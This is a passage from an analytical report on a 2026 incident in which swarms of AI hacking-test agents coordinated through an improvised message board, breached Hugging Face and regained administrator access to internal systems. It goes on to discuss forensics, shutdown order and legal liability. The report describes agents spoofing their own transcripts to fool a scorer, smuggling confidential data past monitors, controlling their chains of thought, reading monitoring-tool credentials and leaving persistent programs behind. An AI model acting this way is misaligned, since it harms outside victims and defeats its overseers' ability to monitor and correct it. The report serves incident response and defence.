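OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If OpenAI counts from that first disclosure of data, the page would have come before an agent posted the users' credentials that the attack relied on. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made it about its own system in retrospect, when it knew which behaviour to look for. It does not report how many false pages the same system would have raised during those weeks. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. A page would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the runs.

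### Harder to monitor through the chain of thought

The July agents described their plans in detail, but later models may not. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. On average across its tests, the monitors that could read the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, while the monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra.

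The better result for actions may not hold for later models, which may be better at hiding what they do. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol hid them in subtler places such as captions and image data. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures badly.

Astra does worse mainly because it writes shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost none. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended this. Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. Researchers gave models problems with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question,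 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so difficult plans may still leave readable traces. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol, which tried to break into decoy systems in 56% of test runs, while Astra did so in none. But in AISI's tests for the system card, which used simulated hacking challenges whose rules did not mention internet access, Astra acted against targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500.

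A deployer should therefore expect fewer incidents from a model like Astra but less warning from its reasoning. Losing that warning may weaken the monitoring of a group less than the monitoring of a single agent, because cooperating agents still leave traces even if they write nothing in their chains of thought. They could encrypt their messages, but an unreadable file passing between agents with unrelated tasks would be reason enough to investigate.

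### Why stopping the agents may not stop the operation

On July 19, six days after agents stole the signing key for OpenAI's package store, other agents running a different internal model regained administrator access from leftovers in the store. The leftovers included code for using the key. Stopping every agent from the first attack, or even withdrawing the model behind it, would not have prevented the later agents from regaining access.

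The agents also had more than five hours to act while OpenAI worked out what was happening. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but deployers should keep monitoring tools' credentials out of reach of the agents being monitored.

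Agents may also leave working programs behind. During the July attack, they placed one on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Such a program can keep running after the agent that installed it has stopped, and another agent that can write to the dataset can take it over.

### The order of a shutdown

Each part of an operation can restore others, so a shutdown should begin with whatever can rebuild the most.

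1. Stop the agents. Running agents can find new credentials, open new channels and copy files elsewhere. Responders should freeze machines where they can, to preserve evidence, and block new runs from starting.
2. Revoke the credentials. This locks out any agent that responders missed and any program left behind. They also have to replace stolen signing keys, because anyone who holds one can make new credentials after the old ones are gone.
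3. Close the channels. Responders disable message boards and outside accounts so that surviving or future agents cannot find each other or collect instructions.
4. Remove the stored artefacts. Responders copy notes, tools and keys to a place that agents cannot read, then delete them from caches, package stores and outside services.

Reversing this order would give the agents time to undo the responders' work. If responders delete a note while its readers are still running, an agent can post it again. If they close a board but leave the credentials valid, agents can use them to create another. But several teams can work at once, and responders should not wait for the last agent to stop before revoking a credential that gives control of a whole system. OpenAI began stopping the runs more than seven hours before it deleted an administrator account that an agent had created on July 19.

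Responders also have to decide which agents belong to the operation. Halting every agent on a given type of evaluation would have suited the July board, where the agents were taking ExploitGym. It would have worked less well in May, when agents from unrelated runs were leaving notes for each other. To stop a group like that, responders need to halt every agent that has used a particular folder or credential, which they can do only if the logs record which agents read and wrote what.

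The rule about missing evidence also applies to the shutdown, so responders should treat the operation's status as unknown until they have accounted for every agent and credential on their list. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack. But on July 29, OpenAI shut down another version from that family, which had been running with little traffic.

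## Reconstructing what happened and which agent did what

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes many thousands of actions by a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and states that the company did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but did not know that they recorded a break-in at another company. Nobody could work out which agent had done what until investigators had a reason to combine the two sets of records.

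### What the victim could see

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. The agents had taken over this environment and ran the attack from it. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from there. The staff then matched the commands in those logs to entries in Hugging Face's own logs to see what the commands had done.

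On July 16, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 events. It published a fuller timeline on July 27, after OpenAI had come forward. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, took place on July 11.

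The log was hard to read, partly because the agents had split up and encrypted many of their programs. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the logged events were full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI attackers sharply increase the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret.

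Hugging Face therefore had AI agents read the log, build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, even though Hugging Face was the victim. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Wijk and colleagues later had a similar problem with OpenAI's model until OpenAI turned off the filters for them. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model for this work before they need it.

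The reconstruction established the damage well. For example, Hugging Face could tell that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests ExploitGym and CyberGym. The reconstruction was much less useful for telling the agents apart. The summary refers to "the agent" in the singular, although OpenAI's transcripts point to about 700 attackers. Many agents had used the same outside machine, so their commands reached Hugging Face from one place. The 6,280 clusters are groups of actions, so investigators cannot use them to count agents. The 17,600 actions are a minimum, since they include only what Hugging Face could recover.

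### How the two investigations became one

After the alert of July 19, OpenAI's responders found that agents had put a file on an outside software storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user account. Its owner's credential had been exposed on the internet, and the agents had used the account since July 9 to store stolen credentials, programs and results. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from this account and contacted Hugging Face.

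According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and this made OpenAI realise that the two incidents were the same. Matching credentials are fairly weak evidence by themselves, because two unconnected thieves can hold the same password, especially if its owner has left it on the public internet, as some Hugging Face users had. OpenAI writes only that the match made a connection possible.

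Two further matches from Hugging Face's investigation made the case much stronger. One was the network name of OpenAI's package store, which an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use. The other was the Organization 1 account, to which both companies had traced their intruders.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the network name by July 16, or would have known whose it was. A company that runs agents could help investigators who find such a name in a log by giving its internal systems names that outsiders can recognise and publishing a contact for reports about them.

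The three matches established which organisation the agents belonged to. To find out which agents had done what, somebody had to read the transcripts.

### Six days with the transcripts

The main message board was less busy than its 1.2 million entries suggest, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and stored each piece as a separate entry. After reassembling the pieces, Wijk and colleagues identified around 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

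The roughly 1,300 transcripts were the larger job. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, more than thirty years of full-time work. The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or around $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free of charge.

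The researchers' first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test the set, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

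For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI used a broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym agents that had interacted with the board. This was a better way to choose transcripts than searching for known signs of an intrusion, which mostly finds agents whose behaviour investigators already understand. Searching for every agent that used a shared resource can also find agents whose role is still unknown.

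From the larger set, the researchers also learned that PHASEONE, which appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments. They had earlier taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

### From a message to its author

The names on the board were unreliable, but the transcript of the agent that wrote a message contains the command that created it. An investigator can therefore find the writer by searching the transcripts for that command, then find the readers by searching for agents that received the text when they read the board. A series of these links between writers and readers shows how an idea or an assignment passed from agent to agent.

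The volunteer's script that revealed part of the scorer's command shows why this is useful. Wijk and colleagues traced the idea to agent 49903, which proposed such scripts on July 9. The main coordinator read about the first attempts and appointed three agents, one after another, to continue the work. They eventually recruited the volunteer, and about half a dozen other agents helped with its script. Agent 49903 had removed its own script minutes before finishing, to avoid failing its task. A log of results would show only the volunteer and omit about ten other agents that contributed.

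The researchers tested the final set of transcripts with another 100 random messages. An analysis agent found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For six more it found the agent, or a script the agent had left running, but not the exact action. It could not trace one message at all. (The researchers' detailed breakdown lists seven cases in the middle group, which would add up to 101, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

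From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the set includes the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because transcripts in the set can have parts missing. The sample supports the first estimate reasonably well. If agents outside the set had sent 5% of messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of their messages only about 4% of the time. But the check covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package store, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

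### Missing memories and estimated times

Some of the gaps came from resets, which occasionally returned an agent's machine to an earlier state and erased the agent's memory of everything since then. The same period disappeared from its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had been reset. Its chain of thought included questions about messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of agents' activity after they found the board.

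Other transcripts ended too early. One sampled message appeared about three and a half hours after the last entry in its author's transcript, because a program the agent had started was still posting. The researchers also had very little material from before July 6, when OpenAI's repairs wiped the earlier board. They saw only one transcript from that period, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

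The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160, they would estimate 14:30 for step 130. This works if the steps take similar amounts of time. If the agent spent forty minutes waiting at step 110, the real time of step 130 would be closer to 14:50.

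The researchers checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions, and found it quite accurate in most cases. However, one transcript seemed to show an agent tampering with its records before the board existed, which the researchers think is probably a mistake in the order or the timing. Such errors matter most when investigators want to know which agent did something first. If two agents made the same discovery 10 minutes apart, a 15-minute error could lead investigators to credit the wrong one or hold it responsible.

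### Altered transcripts

Some agents changed the evidence to fool the scorer, and they quickly got better at it. On July 9, they could add false text to the recorded result of a command. By July 11, they could hide the real result, and later that morning they could run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

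At least 96 transcripts (7%) contain falsified records, and every case that Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious test. They found no agent that had used the method to hide part of the attack or had managed to rewrite earlier entries. The method's limits also help investigators, because an agent had to prepare the deception with commands that appear in its transcript and could not read results that the transcript did not show.

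However, the 7% is a minimum, because the automated search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. More skilful alterations would also be harder to find, so the harmless examples may just be the easiest to catch. The researchers reply that agents would probably have passed through intermediate stages before they could erase all traces, and that they saw no such stages. This argument is good for the period up to July 13 but weaker for the days that followed, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

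The same uncertainty applies to the board. Agents tried to delete messages, and the researchers found no successful attempt. But OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents regained administrator access to the store.

An investigator can reduce these doubts by checking a transcript against a record the agent could not change. If a transcript shows a harmless command when Hugging Face's servers logged an intrusion from the same agent, the transcript is probably wrong. Companies therefore need to preserve their logs after such an incident, even if the other side already has an account that looks complete.

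### The analyst had taken part

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read most of the evidence, had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them. Reading so many conversations between cooperating agents might have encouraged it to side with the agents. The researchers noticed no lies, but they doubt they would have caught them all.

Many ordinary mistakes were caught in the analysis agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent under review had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as a harmless diagnostic. One analysis agent's summary failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and another analysis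 agent defended the submission on the grounds that the message board had approved it.

The researchers checked samples by hand but could not read everything, because the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and single messages were hard to understand without their context. The researchers' message counts are therefore more reliable than their descriptions of motives or of how impressive the teamwork was. A person can check a message against the command that wrote it, but whether an agent was sincerely helping its peers is a matter of interpretation, and a sympathetic analyst can misjudge it across hundreds of transcripts.

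A second reading of the evidence by another developer's model would help, since that model would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Hugging Face did something like this by accident when the commercial models refused its requests. Both models could still misread the same confusing evidence, so people would have to examine the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree.

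### Finding the mistake that made a task fail

Computer scientists have studied a smaller version of this problem, in which a team of agents fails at a task and somebody wants to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark with records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each record with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

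The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to what an investigator could achieve today. The gap between them is still informative, because an investigator can sometimes guess the agent from its role, for example by suspecting the programmer when a program crashes. Finding the step requires working out what would have happened after each possible correction.

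The message tracing of August 2026 appears far more successful, with 93 exact matches out of 100, but the task was easier. It only required searching transcripts for the command that wrote each message. Determining how a message affected the other agents requires knowing what they would have done without it, which transcripts don't record.

In principle, investigators could test whether a particular factor affected the outcome by running the agents again without it. But Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Even with access, one repetition would not have been enough, because agents make different choices each time they run, and a small early change can alter what a large group goes on to do.

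### When other agents would have done the same

The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose five agents in the accounting example each send a command that deletes a customer's invoices, and any one of the commands is enough. The invoices would have been deleted without agent A, so by this test agent A did not cause the deletion. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so an investigator who relied on the test would conclude that none of the agents caused it.

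Copies of one model are especially likely to create this problem because they tend to produce the same ideas. The agent that set up the main board in July did not know that others had been exchanging messages in another part of the package store for about five hours. OpenAI found that two agents separately gained control of the machines around their sandboxes on July 9. Two days later, within about half an hour of each other, two agents found different ways to replace a recorded command. If OpenAI had removed any one of these agents in advance, another would probably have produced a similar result.

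### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for such cases. The investigator asks how many other things would have to change before this agent's act made the difference. If the smallest possible number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each score 1. An act scores 0 if no such change would make it decisive.

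Now suppose the invoice database is locked and agent F finds a way to unlock it. Agents A to E each send the deletion command, which works only on an unlocked database.

| Agent | Other changes needed before its act is decisive | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each of A to E | 4 (the other four do not send the command) | 1/5 |
| F, if only F unlocked the database | 0 | 1 |
| F, if agent G also unlocked it separately | 1 (G does not unlock it) | 1/2 |

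The measure identifies agent F as the most important link, although F never touched an invoice. This can help investigators of a swarm focus on a shared discovery instead of the hundreds of agents that used it.

F's score is no lower if another agent would have unlocked the database an hour later had F not done so. That other agent never acted, and the investigator can hold its inaction fixed when asking what would have happened without F. The score therefore reflects what the agents actually did and does not predict whether removing F in advance would have saved the invoices.

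The scores also depend on how the investigator describes the connections between the agents. Suppose the database was never locked, and F only posted a message telling the others to delete the invoices, without which none of them would have acted. The investigator can now imagine that F posts nothing but agent A sends its command anyway. With that single change, A's command alone determines whether the invoices are deleted, so A scores 1/2 instead of 1/5. F still scores 1. To choose between the two descriptions, the investigator has to know whether F made the deletion possible or only prompted it, and needs records of who read F's message and what they did next.

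The same question arises for the agent 38148c, which first got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. According to Hugging Face, the data included the source code of the program that processed datasets. Agents later used a second flaw in the same part of that program to run their own commands. If they needed the source code to do this, 38148c's discovery was necessary for both steps and scores 1 for each. If they found the second flaw independently, the discovery may score 0 for the later step.

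### Causation and blame

These scores can't be used to divide damages among those responsible, because they aren't shares of a total and can add up to more than 1. In the locked-database example, F scores 1 and the other five together score another 1. The engineer who started the agents could also score 1. So could OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on July 7, since the July attack would not have happened in the same way without it.

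Members of large groups also get very small scores. If 700 agents each sent a command that was sufficient on its own, each would score 1/700, while a lone agent that did the same thing would score 1. It would be strange to excuse an agent's conduct, or a company's failure to prevent it, because hundreds of other agents joined in.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately for this reason and make it depend on what the agent believed when it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure of blame still leaves out intentions and duties. If agent F had unlocked the database for a backup that the engineer had approved, it would score just as high for causing the deletion as if it had wanted the invoices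 deleted.

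## Deciding who is responsible for the harm

Agents own no property and cannot appear in court, so a victim who knows which agent caused the damage still has to find a person or company that must pay for it. After a swarm attack there are often several candidates, and each may have a reasonable excuse.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He was writing about government officials, who contribute to decisions in so many ways that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. People usually blame someone only if that person knew or should have known what was happening, could have acted differently, and helped cause the harm. In a large organisation, it can be hard to find anyone who clearly meets all three conditions.

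The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Many people write a program, often at several companies, and she observed that they can also blame the computer. The events at OpenAI before the July attack fit her description quite well.

| Contributor | Part in the events | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who set up the package store | Gave unrelated runs one credential | They did not expect agents to leave each other notes |
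| Team that saw the message board in May | Its observation never reached the people who later restarted the tests | It may have had no authority over those runs |
| On-call staff on June 27 | Advised that the run could continue | They seem not to have known that agents had administrator access |
| Leaders of the July response | Let testing resume on July 7 | They did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered |
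| One of the 700 agents | Joined the attack | The attack would have gone on without it |

In such cases, Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they caused and knew, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. The law, however, treats a company as a legal person that is generally liable for what its employees do at work, so Hugging Face would not have to prove which OpenAI employee made the decisive mistake. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer, the deployer and the operator are separate organisations that can blame one another.

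Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, so a penalty works only if it reaches someone who can change how agents run. Agents may also do things that no person intended or imagined. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap", arguing that it is unfair to blame people for the actions of a learning machine they can neither predict nor control. The gap is narrower in law than in ethics, because most claims for compensation do not require anyone to have intended the harm.

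### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The claimant can choose which human decision to challenge. Hugging Face, for example, could challenge the July 7 restart by arguing that a careful company would first have found out how its agents were communicating. It would not need to show which agent took which file.

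American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, a test that comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an outsider to lose $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per agent, so a $50,000 monitoring system would be excessive for one agent. For 30,000 agents the expected loss is $3 million, and the same system is cheap. A court should therefore look at the decision to run the whole fleet, since each agent taken separately seems too safe to need the precaution.

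Causation is harder to prove when several agents each did enough to cause the harm, like the five that sent the command to delete the invoices. The claim can still succeed, because courts have long treated each of several sufficient causes as a cause. If all five agents belong to one company, it hardly matters which of them caused the harm.

Identifying which agent caused the harm matters more if the agents belong to five companies and only one command did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The victim of an attack involving several companies' agents could use the same argument, but would have to show that every company had been careless. The argument also works best when all the possible culprits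 are in court, which is unlikely if some of the agents ran on stolen accounts.

Defendants can also argue that the agents' behaviour was unforeseeable. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm is reasonable, since a company cannot take precautions against a danger it cannot anticipate, and would struggle to insure against it. But courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. OpenAI could have foreseen that hacking agents with reduced safeguards might attack a real system without predicting that they would make a message board out of folder names. The argument also gets weaker with each incident. It was much stronger in early May than on July 7, and since the reports of August 26 every developer has been able to read how such a group of agents forms.

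Even a claimant who proves carelessness may recover little. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. The costs of investigating an intrusion and replacing credentials may count as such losses.

### Strict liability and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant must prove that the activity caused the harm and that the activity falls into a category the rule covers. The traditional examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards resembles both in some ways, but a court would have to extend the rule to cover it. American courts also consider whether reasonable care could remove the danger. A developer that argues in its defense that sandboxes work well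 would therefore weaken the case for strict liability, but make it easier to argue that the developer was negligent with its own sandbox.

Strict liability suits risks that only the developer can reduce. Hugging Face could improve its own security, but it had no influence over OpenAI's training, its test problems or the number of agents it started. Negligence liability encourages companies to be careful each time they do something, but gives them little reason to do it less often. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in 1980, and it applies especially well to swarms.

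Suppose the $50,000 monitoring system cuts the risk by 90%. The expected loss to outsiders is then $10 per agent, or $300,000 for all 30,000. If each agent's run is worth only $5 to the company, the agents do more harm than good. Under a negligence rule, a company that has bought the system is no longer negligent, so it pays nothing for the remaining losses and keeps running the agents. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $300,000 for runs worth $150,000, so it would have a reason to run fewer agents.

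A claimant also does not have to find where in a large swarm somebody was careless, but must still show whose agents did the damage. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), expects liability to make guardrails a core product requirement. He says insurers could have the same effect by refusing to cover agents that run without fixed limits and monitoring.

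The main objection to strict liability is that it would also punish careful companies. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that making software companies pay for every harmful error "will kill off software development". In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they had taken certain basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package, and leave other companies liable. The computer scientist James Mickens replies that this may be difficult in practice, because threats keep changing and the rule would have to define compliance clearly.

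A safe harbour limits a company's liability if it has taken a listed set of steps. This rewards good practice, and small companies know what they have to do. For swarms, the list would have to cover the agents as a group. If it only required a sandbox and a separate task for each agent, OpenAI might have qualified in July. The list should also cover shared services, communication between agents and what staff do after an alert, and somebody would have to update it after each new kind of incident.

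### Product liability and the new EU directive

A claimant in an American product liability case usually has to prove that a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and claimants are already testing the question. A complaint described by Tech Observer accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and pleads each as both strict liability and negligence.

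Copies of one model share its flaws, so evidence about a few agents may be enough to prove a defect in thousands. But a group can fail even when no agent in it has an obvious defect. The developer will then blame the way the deployer connected the agents, and the deployer will blame the model for cooperating when it should not have.

The EU has settled some of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, which governs products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

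The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help a claimant whose case depends on thousands of transcripts held by the defendant.

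Two other provisions suit groups of agents. First, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it when they judge whether it is defective. A developer therefore cannot rely entirely on tests of one agent alone. Second, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

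However, the directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A person could sue if an agent deleted their family photographs, for example. In addition, most of the July attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not placed on the market. A manufacturer may also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.

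### Acting on someone else's behalf

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant has to prove the employment relationship, the employee's wrongful act and its connection with the job. The rule assumes that the employee is a person who can commit a legal wrong, so it does not fit an AI agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

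A company cannot treat its software as a separate legal person to avoid responsibility, which helps claimants. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But if an agent cannot commit a legal wrong, there is none to attribute to the company, so the claimant needs another basis for the claim, such as negligence.

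Courts or lawmakers could extend the employer's rule to AI agents. A deployer would then answer for the workers started by its coordinator, just as an employer answers for employees hired by a manager. Deciding which actions are part of the job would be difficult. OpenAI's agents broke into another company partly to find out how their own test was scored. The break-in was connected with their task, but OpenAI did not want it. The decision would be harder still if one company's agent followed instructions from another company's agent.

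California's law AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, limits the defences available to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains.

AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but it does not make developers strictly liable. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could argue, for example, that it had no reason to expect an attack, or that exposed passwords contributed to the damage. When a swarm causes the harm, a company cannot blame an agent that nobody appointed as coordinator, but the law does not settle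 how several companies should share the loss.

The same concern leads critics to complain that companies use the word "rogue" to deflect blame. Montel argues that the word makes engineering failures look like rebellion, and that models almost always do what their developers optimised them to do. Richard Werner of the security company TrendMicro accepts in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that the AI acted on its own, but considers this irrelevant to who is responsible. He compares the situation to a bank's fraud-detection system freezing every customer's account.

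Both men work for companies that sell security products, but they are right about compensation. OpenAI's own findings support part of Montel's argument, since training had rewarded agents for tampering with their environment and for cooperating through improvised channels. But OpenAI did not ask for the attack, and some agents recognised that it was not allowed. Those facts matter far more to a prosecutor than to a victim trying to recover its losses.

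### Computer crime

Computer crime laws generally apply only when someone knowingly or intentionally entered a system without permission. People in the GTG-1002 campaign fit this description because they chose the targets and approved the use of stolen credentials. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents gained access, but no person is known to have wanted them to.

A lawsuit filed on September 29 by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) tests whether OpenAI can be held liable under California's computer crime law. California lets the owner of a computer sue directly for a breach of this law. LASST, which was not a victim of the intrusion, instead relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge unlawful business practices if it has itself lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this condition because its staff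 spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing their usual work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, which gives the argument some support.

LASST also has to show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused someone to access them, "knowingly and without permission". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". The complaint cites OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

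AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not establish that the company knew what they were doing. A court would still have to decide whether what an agent writes in its chain of thought can count as the company's knowledge, which seems doubtful if agents are merely instruments. OpenAI says nobody there connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after it ended. Wilful blindness usually means that someone strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The public evidence looks more like a failure to pass on information, although documents from the lawsuit could change that.

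The claimant might try to add together what different employees knew. An American appeals court allowed this in 1987, when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, but other courts have been reluctant to do the same. This method would show that OpenAI as a whole knew about the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the package store, but not that it knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face.

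Australia is considering an offence that avoids the problem. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of another incident, in which an OpenAI agent entered a government portal that held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

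Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. They could focus on the precautions, much as a claimant does in negligence, but a conviction would carry a criminal penalty. The description covers only the company that developed the model, but the deployer often controls a swarm's permissions and channels. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a swarm contains models from several developers.

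### When one party cannot pay

Montel suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company controlled. The deployer would pay if it had given an agent excessive access, and the developer would pay if the model broke limits the developer had promised. This works for many accidents with one agent. But neither rule applies if every agent had sensible permissions and kept to its limits, and the damage came only from their combined actions. A court would then have to divide the loss among several companies.

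Suppose a swarm causes a payment company to lose $10 million. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the model's developer, 30% to the start-up that ran the agents and 20% to a hosting company that ignored warnings. The start-up is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Party | Share | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays if the solvent parties are jointly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
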